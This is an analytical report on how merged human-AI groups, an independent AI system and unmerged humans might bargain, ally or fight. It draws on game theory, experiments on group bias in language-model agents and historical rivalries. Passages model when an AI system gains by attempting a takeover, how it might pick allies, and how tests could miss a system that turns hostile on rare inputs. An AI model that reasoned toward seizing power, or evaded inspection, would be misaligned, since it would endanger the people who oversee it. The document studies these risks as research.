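The conclusion that a sufficiently patient system will fight relies heavily on the assumption that takeovers always succeed. If a failed attempt ends in the system's destruction, then with a 1% risk of shutdown and a further loss of just 1, the patient system should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 52%. The paper also draws on a mathematical result that almost all randomly chosen goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. But developers don't choose goals at random, and the paper finds that a system has no motive for confrontation if it attaches a large enough penalty to harming or disobeying people.

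The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that peace in a world with several AI systems probably requires every advanced system to lose by seizing power. If even one would gain, it could draw all the others into a conflict. One system might attack people simply to get ahead of another. The presence of several human groups would add further dangers. A group that feared its rival's AI system might try to capture it or offer it rewards for changing sides.

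The conjecture may be too pessimistic, because rivals can also make a takeover less likely to succeed. In the four-actor example, the independent AI system has 20 units of power and would face 80 if the other three united against it. At those odds, a system that needed a better than even chance of success would stay at peace. But if it could persuade North to join it, they would have 60 units against the other two's 40.

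## Which side people and AI systems would take

The three human groups might unite against the independent AI system, or North might join it, depending on whom each actor regards as its own side. De Garis expects people to divide over merging, which would put North and South together against the unmerged. Altman feared a fight between humans and machines, which would unite all three human groups unless the AI partners inside North and South joined the independent system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for alliances between humans and AI systems, because some AI systems may share humanity's values or need its help. People might also stay loyal to their countries and employers, in which case merged and unmerged citizens of the same state would fight on the same side.

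### Deals that never settle

Suppose the four actors are dividing resources worth 100, and any alliance with more than half of the world's power can take everything and share it as it likes. North has 40 units of power, South 30, the independent AI system 20 and the unmerged group 10. The smallest alliances that can win are:

- North and South, with 70
- North and the independent AI system, with 60
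- South, the independent AI system and the unmerged group, with 60

North and the unmerged group together have exactly 50, and so do South and the AI system, so a war between those two pairs would be a deadlock.

Suppose North and South agree to split the resources 60–40. The AI system can offer North 70 and keep 30, which is better for both North and the AI system. South, left with nothing, can offer the AI system 40 and the unmerged group 10 and keep 50. North then offers South 60 and keeps 40. The original allies are back together on different terms, and the AI system can make North another offer.

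This would happen with any starting division. A division is safe only if the members of every winning alliance hold all 100 between them, because otherwise they could gain by taking the rest. North and South can win together, so they must hold everything, which leaves the AI system and the unmerged group with nothing. North and the AI system can also win together, so South must have nothing either, and North must hold all 100. But the other three can then take it from North. The bargaining never settles because no actor belongs to every winning alliance.

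Overturning a deal usually involves some loss, and this can stop the cycle. If the fighting would destroy a third of the resources, the only division safe from being overturned gives North, South and the AI system a third each and the unmerged group nothing. If it would destroy 40 of the 100, more divisions are safe. One gives North 40 and the others 20 each. It is safe because every winning alliance already holds at least the 60 that would survive a war. Another gives the unmerged group nothing, so the threat of a destructive war makes a generous settlement for them possible but doesn't guarantee it.

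Each side also has to consider whether its allies could turn on it after they win. If North and the AI system won together and shared the gains in proportion to their power, North would be twice as strong as the AI system and could defeat it. If the AI system won with South and the unmerged group, South would hold half of the alliance's power, too little to defeat the other two together. A cautious AI system might therefore choose the second alliance, even for a smaller share of the gains.

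### How much each actor's support is worth

The Shapley–Shubik index measures an actor's bargaining power by how often its support turns a losing alliance into a winning one. The four actors can join an alliance one at a time in 24 orders. North's arrival is decisive in 10 of them, South's in 6, the independent AI system's in 6 and the unmerged group's in 2. Their index values are therefore 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12.

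The AI system has only two-thirds of South's power but matters as much as South, because either could serve as North's partner and both are needed to beat North. The unmerged group matters only when South and the AI system have joined forces and need a little more power to beat North. Small changes in power can change these values a great deal.

| Power of North, South, AI system, unmerged | North's index | South's index | AI system's index | Unmerged group's index |
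|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 5/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 |
| 41, 29, 20, 10 | 6/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 |
| 39, 31, 20, 10 | 4/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 | 0 |
| 51, 25, 16, 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one unit of power moves from South to North, the unmerged group alone can give North a majority, and the group's index doubles. If one unit moves from North to South, South and the AI system can win without the unmerged, whose index falls to zero. Nobody could measure power this precisely, so a rival might court or ignore the unmerged because of a rough guess. Once North has more than half the power, it can win alone, and nobody else's choice of side affects the outcome.

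The index assumes that every actor is willing to join every other. Suppose the unmerged refuse to fight beside an AI system. The alliance of three can no longer form, so every remaining winning alliance includes North. South and the AI system then have to outbid each other for North's support, and the only safe division gives everything to North, the strongest merged group. The outcome can therefore depend on how strongly people and AI systems favour their own kind.

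### AI systems that prefer AI-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour items that another model has described. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own. Each model then chose between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same item. It saw every pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. Thirteen research assistants also made choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often the models and the assistants chose the AI-written descriptions produced by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

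| Item | Choices by models | Choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

If the AI-written descriptions were simply better, people should have chosen them about as often as the models did. The comparison is rough because there were few people and they could also say they had no preference. With text by the older GPT-3.5, the difference disappeared for films. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) likewise found that people had little preference between unlabeled human and AI text.

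The models don't seem to prefer their own text to that of other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing 21,828 of these choices. Some models write descriptions that every model likes, and some choose AI text more readily than others. After allowing for both tendencies, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could easily be chance. The study would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points, but it can't rule out one of less than about 4. All five models are now old. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on that business.

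If newer systems share this preference, South's AI partners would like a proposal from North's AI partners about as much as one from their own side. An unmerged person could benefit too, by having a chatbot write her proposals. People who won't or can't use AI even for that would lose out. In the product test, a seller's own description would have been chosen over GPT-4's only about one time in nine. Laurito and colleagues call the price of avoiding this disadvantage a "gate tax". They also imagine a future in which only AI agents and the firms that own them can use the best models, and gradually come to trade mainly with each other. The unmerged group's tenth of the world's power could then shrink through lost sales, even if no one had decided to exclude the group.

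### Whether AI agents treat people as outsiders

People favour their own group on very slight grounds. In 1971, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues found that dividing people by trivial differences, such as which abstract painter they preferred, was enough to produce favouritism (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026, *LLMs Trust Their Own*). In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and his colleagues, people went along with an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when nobody mentioned groups, 58% when their own group gave the answer, and 8% when a rival group did.

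Language models have picked up some human group biases from the writing they learn from. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences such as "We are…". Nearly all the models trained only to predict text praised their own group and disparaged others, as did some models also trained to follow instructions.

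Two experiments tested whether AI agents treat humans as an outgroup. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, put 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them choose among 13 ways of dividing points between two others. In one version, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, and lower-numbered options gave more to the agent's own group and less to the other. When the recipients came from different groups, the average choice was 4.2, which gives about 15 points to the agent's own group and 9 to the other. When the experimenters told all 64 agents that the other group was human, the average rose to 6.7, close to an equal split.

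This restraint depended on the agents believing what they had been told about whether the others were human. When Wang and colleagues tampered with those beliefs, the favouritism returned. Groups that communicate through AI partners might have the same problem, because an agent may not be able to tell whether a human wrote a message it receives.

Soffer and colleagues adapted the wrong-answer experiment to 12 openly available models. They showed each model seven other participants giving the same wrong answer to a question, and counted how often it switched from its own answer to theirs.

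| Who gave the wrong answer | How often models adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no group label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| The model's own arbitrary colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |

Compared with unlabelled participants, the models trusted other AI systems slightly more and humans slightly less, though the difference for humans could be due to chance. They trusted a rival colour group much less than they trusted humans. Soffer and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to defer to humans, or that the models treated unlabelled participants as human anyway. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they followed the unlabelled majority only 6.7% of the time, and most of the group effects faded. An AI partner that reasons before acting may therefore show less group bias than one that answers immediately.

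A correct answer from the other group could make the models err more often. On average, they followed their own group's wrong answer 16.7% of the time, but 21.4% of the time when one member of the other group gave the right answer. If North's AI partners reacted this way in a crisis, a true warning from South could leave them more convinced of a mistake. The increase also disappeared when the models reasoned step by step.

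Labels about values influenced the models more than labels about being human. When the researchers described the other participants as "safety-aligned", the models followed their wrong answer 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% when they were described as not safety-aligned. This gives some support to the idea that AI systems would side with those who seem to share their values. But the label was only a claim, which a hostile group could also make.

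### Favouritism that agents learn

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) separated the effect of a group's name from the effect of experience. Eighteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, played in small societies, usually of eight agents in two arbitrary groups. For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of another. Each agent then made more choices, some with its memory of those rounds and some without.

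The group name alone had a large effect only when giving points away did not reduce what the model kept. With no history, GPT-4.1 mini gave its own group 6.2 points more than the other when it could keep nothing for itself. When it could keep points, the gap fell to 1.8. Memories of the ten rounds then added another 3.8. History had a similar or larger effect on most of the OpenAI models, and the effect extended to strangers with the same group label.

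Chen also gave agents invented histories of how others had behaved. When they read that everyone had shared equally, they showed little favouritism. When they read that their own group had favoured the other side, every model favoured the other side too. GPT-6 Astra shared evenly in real play, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading that others had favoured theirs. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism. The agents also responded to how individuals had behaved. When a member of their own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

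If merged groups' AI partners behave like this, how merged and unmerged people treat each other early on could matter more than who is merged. The systems might learn to deal fairly or to discriminate from how people treat each other over a few years. But these histories were just text that the agents read, so whoever controls an AI partner's memory could change whom it favours by altering its record of the past.

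Some of Chen's agents could also leave their group. When they were offered a free move to another group, even a richer one, none accepted on 8 of the 15 models, and at most a tenth did on 6 more. When a richer group invited them, 93% of the GPT-4o agents accepted, but almost none did on six of the stronger models. However, after two members of their own group had persecuted them while the rest went along, at least 92% of agents on 14 models gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave.

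Whether agents left also depended on having somewhere else to go. With only two groups, persecuted agents had no reason to leave, since they could only join their persecutors. When Chen added a neutral third group, many paid to move there, including agents run on some models whose agents had all said they would stay. In a world with several powers, an AI system that seems loyal in a dispute between two of them might leave if another offered refuge.

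None of these experiments measures political loyalty, which means standing by an ally when someone else offers more. Suppose North offers the independent AI system 30 units of resources and South offers it 40. A slight preference for North's prose would not make up for the 10-unit difference. A model can prefer AI-written advertisements and still obey its owner in every dispute between people and machines. Chen's experiment, in which agents gave up points to leave, comes closest to a test of loyalty, but it was a game and no human took part. The goals a developer trained into a merged group's AI partner would probably matter more than any of the biases in these studies.

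### People with more than one loyalty

A merged person may also be a citizen, a parent, an employee and a member of a church, and these ties can give her conflicting loyalties. Suppose two countries are the same size, and half of each has merged with North's system and half with South's. A randomly chosen member of North and a randomly chosen member of South then have a 50% chance of being from the same country. If 90% of one country joins North and 90% of the other joins South, the chance falls to 18%. A war between North and South would then be almost the same as a war between the two countries, and far fewer people would have friends on both sides.

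Governments could push people towards the second arrangement by banning foreign AI systems or paying for a national one. Companies might work against it by selling the same system everywhere. Merging could also directly change the ties between groups. An AI partner might translate for its user and help her keep friends in the other group. It might also replace those friendships, or describe her neighbours in ways that make them seem hostile.

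People's opinions about AI won't necessarily depend on whether they have merged. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska et al., 2024) reports that many people now think AI could never be conscious, and lists ideological disagreement on the subject as a possible source of geopolitical instability. A merged person might insist that her AI partner feels nothing, while her unmerged neighbour campaigns for its rights. Asking people about brain implants would also be a poor way to predict whom they would fight for, because someone can refuse an implant and still trust his merged daughter more than an unmerged foreigner.

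Members of a group may disagree about which side to take, and the group's choice can depend on how it combines their views. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI systems built on badly combined human feedback could create a basis for conflict between groups of people, or between the systems that represent them. The paper gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options. In this report's version, the voters are members of South, who must decide whether to join North, join the coalition against North or stay neutral.

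| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | North | Coalition | Neutral |
| 4 | North | Neutral | Coalition |
| 9 | Coalition | Neutral | North |
| 4 | Neutral | North | Coalition |
| 2 | Neutral | Coalition | North |

If a first choice earns 2 points and a second choice earns 1, neutrality wins with 25 points, against 24 for the coalition and 20 for North. If South instead drops the option with the fewest first choices, which is neutrality, North beats the coalition by 12 votes to 11. Comparing the options in pairs produces no overall winner, because a majority prefers North to the coalition, the coalition to neutrality, and neutrality to North. If the narrowest of these majorities is ignored, the coalition wins. South's AI partners could therefore truthfully claim to represent their people in any of the three positions, depending on a counting rule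 that most members may never have seen.

Members who lose such a vote might change sides. Suppose North and the independent AI system plan to attack the unmerged group, and a quarter of North's members have relatives in it. If those members joined the unmerged and brought their share of North's power, the alliance's power would fall from 60 units to 50, and it could no longer win. But much of a merged person's power lies in her AI partner and the computers it runs on. If North's developer can switch the partner off when she leaves, she brings the other side little more than her own judgement, which may be poor after years of delegation.

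## What past rival blocs show

Countries have chosen and changed sides for centuries, and political scientists have used that record to study how many great powers make war least likely.

### Two powers or many

In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), the political scientists Deutsch and Singer argued that war should become rarer and less intense as the number of independent powers grows. With many powers, an enemy on one issue is often an ally on another, so few countries become enemies on everything. Each power also has to spread its attention. A country with one rival can watch it constantly, while each of the four actors in the example would have three others to watch. Deutsch and Singer thought this would slow arms races, which depend on each side reacting to the other.

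Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, took the opposite view. He argued that two superpowers could deter each other from attacking and restrain the extremists among their own allies, and that divided attention would lead to miscalculation. Waltz (2000) later added that the strength and unity of coalitions are hard to judge. Two powers can oppose each other in only one way, but even if none stays neutral, four can split into two opposing sides in seven ways and ten in 511.

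Twenty years into this dispute, Wayman pointed out in *Bipolarity and War* that the two sides were partly talking about different things. Waltz was writing mainly about how power is distributed, and Deutsch and Singer mainly about who is friendly with whom. The two did not always match in Europe. During the Second World War it had two hostile camps, but Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all needed each other's help. By the early 1970s two superpowers still dominated Europe, but trade had begun to connect the camps.

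Wayman tested both arguments on the great powers from 1815 to 1965, using the Correlates of War project's data on wars, alliances and national strength. He took measurements about every five years and compared each with the wars of the next five. The two strongest powers held half or less of the great powers' combined strength 34% of the time, and 27% of interstate wars involving great powers began in those periods. War was therefore no more common when power was spread out. But three-quarters of the wars that began in those periods were large, including both world wars, compared with a quarter of those that began when two powers dominated.

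For alliances, Wayman counted each bloc as one pole and each unattached power as another, then divided by the number of great powers. If three of five powers form a bloc, there are three poles, and the result is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. In the twentieth century, the amount of war tended to fall after a move towards more separate poles (a correlation of −0.56), as Deutsch and Singer would expect. In the nineteenth century, war tended to follow looser alliances. Wayman suggests that governments which saw a war coming may have left their blocs to keep their options open, but he couldn't test this.

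Other researchers got different results. Haas (1970) found that two-power systems have fewer but longer wars, nearly the reverse of Wayman's finding. Bueno de Mesquita counted blocs among all countries, not just the great powers, and found that more blocs meant more war in the twentieth century. Wayman objects that this method gives a bloc of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO.

These statistics don't settle the dispute. Wayman's result for twentieth-century alliances relies on about a dozen readings, and he calls his analysis preliminary. His cutoff for power is also awkward, because the number of great powers varied from four to eight, and the two strongest of four always hold at least half. In the four-actor example, North and South hold 70% of the power, so they would easily count as a two-power system. But neither could defend itself against the other three actors, and Waltz's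 case for two powers assumes that they can look after themselves. North and South therefore resemble the great powers of 1914 more than the superpowers of the Cold War.

### Dragged into war in 1914, standing aside in the 1930s

A power that depends on its allies for its own survival may have to follow them into a war it doesn't want. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) calls this chain-ganging, because when one prisoner on a chain falls off a cliff, the others go too. In 1914 Germany feared being left alone between France and Russia if Austria-Hungary collapsed, so it promised to support the Austrians in their quarrel with Serbia. Russia mobilised to help Serbia. Germany's war plan was to defeat France before turning on Russia, so a war in the Balkans would spread to western Europe at once.

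France had tied itself to Russia just as tightly. Russia gave France only lukewarm support during the 1911 crisis over Morocco, and French leaders decided that being abandoned was a greater danger than being dragged into a Balkan war. Some French officials hoped the next war would start in the Balkans, because Russia would then be sure to fight. The First World War destroyed the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian empires.

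In the 1930s the powers made the opposite mistake, which Christensen and Snyder call buck-passing. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead against Germany. Some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would wear each other out. Stalin said in 1939 that his country would not take risks for the benefit of others. As a result, Hitler could take over countries one at a time.

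Christensen and Snyder explain the difference by what leaders believed about attack and defence. In 1914 leaders expected quick victories, so they thought an ally might be lost without immediate help. In the 1930s they remembered the trenches and thought they could safely wait. They were almost exactly wrong both times, since defence had the advantage in 1914 and attack was much more effective by the late 1930s. Republican France had formed a tight alliance with the Russian tsar despite their political differences, so French distrust of Soviet communism seems a less convincing explanation for the buck-passing.

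*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) rejects the theory that allies drag each other into war and denies that the First World War is an example of it, drawing on research into how allies restrain each other. The crisis of November 1912 gives this view some support. France seemed more eager than Russia for Russian military measures against Austria-Hungary, but Russia held back and there was no general war. An alliance could therefore restrain a country as well as draw it into war. The alliances better explain why the war of 1914 spread than why it began.

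North and South could face either problem. Suppose North attacks the independent AI system and captures its 20 units of power. North would then have 60 units against 40 for everyone else, so South might have to defend the AI system even if the system had started the quarrel. But if South thinks the system can hold out alone for a year, it may wait and save its strength. Even the unmerged group's 10 units could draw others into a war. Athens went to war with Corinth partly because it couldn't let Corinth take the navy of Corcyra, a smaller city, and Sparta then had to help Corinth.

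The comparison with 1914 weakens if allied groups depend on the same AI supplier. The supplier might be able to stop a reckless group by cutting off its service, whereas Germany had no comparable way to stop the Austrian army. A common supplier could also give all its customers the same mistaken belief about whether attack or defence has the advantage. The generals of 1914 shared such a belief even without a common supplier, and it took years of heavy casualties to correct them. An update could correct an AI system's mistake overnight, but only if someone had noticed it. Because nobody has fought a war between merged groups, the groups would have to look for such mistakes using simulations or evidence from other kinds of war.

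### Consultation between rivals

The German army invaded France through Belgium, whose neutrality Prussia and the other great powers had guaranteed in 1839. The guarantee came out of the Concert of Europe, an informal system in which the great powers consulted each other before redrawing borders. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet regularly, and they admitted France three years later.

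The Belgian revolt against the Dutch king in 1830 could easily have led to a wider war, because France sympathised with the rebels and the eastern monarchies with the king. The five great powers met in London and agreed that Belgium would be independent but must stay neutral, so that none of them could use it against the others. When the Dutch invaded in 1831, French troops drove them back and then went home.

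No two great powers fought each other between 1815 and 1854, when Britain and France joined the Crimean War against Russia. Consultation doesn't fully explain this, because the powers were exhausted in 1815 and most of their rulers feared revolution at home more than they feared each other. The peace was worse for people who had no part in the consultations. Austria crushed a revolt in Naples in 1821, and the other powers did nothing for the Poles who rose against Russia in 1830. An unmerged group would want a place in any similar arrangement, because North and South could otherwise settle their disputes at its expense.

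Merged groups would find it harder to rely on consultation. The Concert's members could see when a rival's politics changed, because revolutions and new governments are public events, but an update could change what a merged group wants between two meetings without outsiders noticing. Consultation can also be slow. The Belgian settlement took nine years from the revolt to the final treaty, and if North's strength doubled every year, it would be 512 times as strong after that time. AI negotiators could work much faster than nineteenth-century diplomats, but people would have less time to examine the agreements.

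### Two ideologies that avoided direct war

The Cold War is a better match for groups with different values, since the United States and the Soviet Union both thought their own system should spread to the rest of the world. Each could survive a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Their strength also let them refuse to follow an ally. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States made them withdraw.

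The superpowers never openly went to war with each other. In Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, they armed opposing sides or sent their own troops, and those wars killed millions. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea, and both governments kept quiet about it, which made the war easier to contain. North and South might likewise avoid attacking each other but arm rival factions of the unmerged group.

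It is hard to know whether two-power rivalry or nuclear weapons kept the peace. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) notes that traditional theory favoured many powers, while arms-control theory generally treated each additional independent nuclear power as a threat to stability. The superpowers may also have been lucky. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2% a year, they would have had a 40% chance of avoiding one for 45 years.

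Deterrence might be weaker between merged groups than it was between the Cold War superpowers. A nuclear submarine could retaliate even after an enemy had destroyed its country's capital, but a merged group might be unable to respond after a false update. Each superpower also had only one main rival, so it had a fairly good idea of who would be behind a major attack, whereas an anonymous cyberattack on South would leave three suspects.

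Copying could make indirect wars more common. The superpowers had to find local people willing to fight, and their own casualties made some wars unpopular at home. A group that can copy a drone pilot thousands of times needs fewer recruits and loses fewer of its own members. It could also deny that the copies were acting on its orders.

About three million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. A merged group that was losing members could similarly discourage them from leaving by refusing to let them take their AI partner's memories.

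### Rivals who divided a continent

Rivals may also keep the peace with each other by taking from someone weaker. In 1884 and 1885, representatives of fourteen governments, nearly all European, met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming land on the African coast, and no African ruler took part. The governments then settled most of their borders through separate treaties, often drawing lines through places that none of them controlled. In 1898 British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, and France withdrew rather than fight. By 1914 Ethiopia and Liberia were the only independent countries left in Africa, and no two European powers had gone to war over its partition.

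In a comment on Dai's post about AI systems merging, Kokotajlo imagined a member of a Native American tribe predicting that the laws European countries used among themselves would protect the tribe too, if it registered as a nation and signed treaties. That prediction would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could likewise compete fiercely, even fight each other, and still find a way to leave humans out of any deal.

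Hanson doubts that AI systems would naturally unite against people, because people build them and bring them into human society to serve particular owners. Kokotajlo replied with a story about Atlantis, an island that no army can invade. From 1500 its people hire European craftsmen and servants, but their religion forbids them to learn how European technology works. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans would have lost power long before then, even though the Europeans arrived as employees.

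The story depends on the Europeans keeping goals of their own. If North's AI partners faithfully served North's people, the unmerged group would be in the Atlanteans' position instead, because the AI systems running more and more of its economy would serve someone else.

Ethiopia's history is more encouraging. Its emperor bought rifles from several competing European powers, including Italy, and in 1896 his army defeated an Italian invasion. Rivalry can therefore help a weaker group if the rivals will sell it what it needs to defend itself. Ethiopia's large army and difficult terrain also helped. An unmerged group that bought its defences from North would have to worry about whether North could switch them off.

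Kokotajlo (2020) writes that his study of Spanish and Portuguese conquerors, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, "doesn't prove anything about AI, even if it is suggestive". The same caution applies to the colonisation of Africa, because the colonisers came from far away and seldom let Africans become citizens with equal rights, whereas merged and unmerged people would have relatives and friends in common, and an unmerged person who was losing out could decide to merge.

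In another respect, unmerged humans might be worse off than colonised Africans. European rulers needed Africans to grow crops, mine metals and serve in their armies. This need led to forced labour, but it also gave rulers a reason to keep people alive and gave workers some power when they refused to work. Copies of an AI system could do this work instead of unmerged humans. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans".

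### Neighbours who must protect themselves

Merged and unmerged people would probably live in the same cities, so a conflict between them might look more like a civil war than a war between states. In *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, Posen (1993) studied the collapse of empires and multi-ethnic states. After such a collapse, nobody is left to protect everyone, and each community must judge whether its neighbours are a threat, whether the threat is growing and whether it must act immediately.

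Posen thinks these communities can easily frighten each other by accident. A community's strength depends largely on how many of its members will fight for it, and its neighbours can't tell a rally meant for defence from preparations for an attack. They often judge its intentions by what happened in earlier wars, and each community remembers its own injuries best. Small settlements surrounded by another group are hard to defend, so a community that wants to rescue its people may strike first.

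Yugoslavia is Posen's main example of how this leads to war. Croatia's new government frightened the Serbs living there, partly because Croatian fascists had murdered many Serbs during the Second World War. Posen contrasted Yugoslavia with Russia and Ukraine, which were at peace when he wrote. He thought the Soviet nuclear weapons still in Ukraine were one reason. Ukraine had given them up by 1996, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

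Sometimes the government creates the danger. In Somalia, Siad Barre's regime did more to destroy the state than hatred between clans did. Politicians in Yugoslavia also had much to gain from making people afraid. In such cases, a community's fear may be both real and produced by its leaders. Keeping the police and courts running would not be enough if those leaders controlled them.

Posen's argument could apply to merged groups even if the state survived. The police can't reassure an unmerged neighbourhood if they don't understand what the merged people next door are doing. A software release that helped a million AI partners work together would be as ambiguous as a rally, and it could happen in an hour. The geography would be different, though, because a merged family in an unmerged town could call on its whole group for advice and perhaps drones. It would be isolated only if someone cut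 the network, so neighbours might try to cut it.

### Punishing one's own offenders

Most neighbouring communities live in peace, even where the state is weak. James Fearon and David Laitin (1996) offer two explanations in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*. Both are based on the fact that members of a community usually know who among them is dishonest, while outsiders often know only which community a cheat came from.

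A community can deter outsiders from cheating its members by punishing everyone in the cheat's community. Suppose two communities have 1,000 members each, and every member earns 1 a week by dealing with the other community. A member can gain 3 by cheating. If the victim's community stops all dealings for five weeks in response, the cheat loses 5, which is more than the gain. But each boycott also loses the two communities a combined 10,000. If a misunderstanding sets one off every 50 weeks, they lose about a tenth of their trade even though nobody meant to cheat.

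The other way is for the victim's community to leave punishment to the offender's own community, which Fearon and Laitin call in-group policing. A fine of 5 deters the cheat just as well, and nobody else loses anything. A community has good reason to punish its own offenders if it expects a boycott, or something worse, when it lets one off.

Merged groups could be unusually good at identifying offenders among their own members. If AI partners kept reliable records, a group could find an offender within minutes and show the evidence to the victim's group. But the group, or the company behind its AI system, might prefer to hide a fault that would put off customers, so the victim's group would need some way to check the records.

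A shared AI system also makes it harder to treat an offence as one person's fault. Suppose the unmerged think there is a 1% chance that North's system has become hostile, and that the chance of a serious incident in any given month is 50% if it has and 5% if it hasn't. After one month with an incident, the chance that the system is hostile rises to about 9%, and after a second it rises to about 50%. The unmerged would then have good reason to fear everyone in North, however severely North punished the two people involved. To reassure them, North would have to let them inspect the system.

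In-group policing works even less well on an independent AI system that can copy itself. The system could delete the copy that broke the rules but keep the profits and the plan, so it would lose almost nothing. People can also escape punishment by changing groups. If an offender could leave North for South the next day, North's threat to expel him would do little to deter him unless South agreed to honour the penalty.

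### What carries over

Updates to AI systems weaken the encouraging examples more than the discouraging ones. In the encouraging examples, the members of the Concert of Europe, the Cold War superpowers and neighbours who police themselves all learned over years what to expect from each other. If a group updates its AI system every month, and each update has a 1% chance of changing how the system treats outsiders, there is a 70% chance that at least one update will have done so after ten years. Rivals could then learn from the group's early record only if they knew exactly what each update had changed.

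Common suppliers and the freedom to change groups could help or hurt, depending on the circumstances, but copying mostly hurts people without AI partners.

| Comparison | What probably carries over | What probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances of 1914 | A group that can't survive alone may have to fight for a reckless ally | Allies that can't stop each other, if they share a supplier |
| Buck-passing in the 1930s | Groups that expect defence to hold may leave a victim to fight alone | Years to prepare, and a recent war to learn from |
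| Concert of Europe | Rivals can settle disputes by consultation, often at the expense of those left out | Slow, visible changes in what each power wants |
| Cold War | Groups with opposed values can avoid direct war and still fight through others | Only two main rivals, each with a secure means of retaliation |
| Partition of Africa | Rivals can agree to divide what a weaker group owns | The rulers' need for local labour, and the barrier to joining them |
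| Collapse of Yugoslavia | Neighbours without protection may mistake defence for attack | Isolated settlements, as long as the network works |
| In-group policing | A group can prevent feuds by punishing its own offenders | Separate judgement in each member, and offenders who can't be copied |

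## Agreements and institutions that could keep the peace

An agreement can prevent a war only if it deals with the reason the sides would fight. Better information wouldn't help an unmerged group that correctly expects to lose nearly everything once its rival merges, and a charter of rights wouldn't help two groups that disagree about who would win. The table matches causes of war with possible remedies.

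| Why groups might fight | Remedy | Who would have to agree | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| They misjudge each other's strength or aims | Inspection of AI systems | The groups that might fight | That the system inspected is the one in use |
| They can't trust each other's promises | Programs that read each other's code | The groups that might fight | That the program shown is the one that runs |
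| Their demands clash and neither backs down | A less harmful contest | The groups that might fight | That their delegates take the contest as seriously as a war |
| They have no court above them | A jointly built arbiter | Everyone it would judge | How it was trained and who can change it |
| One is about to become much stronger | Limits on pace, or shared access | Everyone who could build advanced AI | Computing power and what new systems can do |
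| The weaker side fears subjection | Rights | The stronger groups | That people can actually use the rights |

### Inspecting a merged person

North could prove facts about its AI system to South without handing the system over. Hammond and colleagues list "privacy-preserving monitoring" among the research directions that might help with commitment and trust. In one possible version, North and South agree on a set of tests and load them onto a sealed computer that neither can open alone. The computer tests North's system and releases only a pass or fail result and a hash, a short string calculated from the system's files. The hash changes if anyone alters the files, so South can use it to check that North's members are using the version that passed.

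South would learn little about North's weaknesses from this, so North would have less reason to refuse. But every update changes the hash, so North would have to delay urgent repairs or run them untested. The tests also wouldn't detect a second system in a building that North hasn't declared, and they can miss rare behaviour. If North's system turns hostile only in response to one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 1% chance of finding that input. South would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance.

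An AI partner also stores years of its user's private conversations and, if the user has an implant, perhaps recordings of brain activity. Inspectors can't leave these out of a test, because Chen found that an agent's record of past events could change whom it favoured. A sealed computer could test the partner with its memories and release only the result. But if the result shows whether a particular person and her partner would support an attack on South, it still reveals her political opinions, and a government could use the same equipment against dissidents.

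In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and the protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against using the technology to monitor employees. These principles would apply almost unchanged to people with implants, but they would do little for someone who has merged through a chatbot, even if the chatbot holds more information about her than an implant would. They would also complicate a peace treaty, because people can't freely consent to an inspection that the treaty requires.

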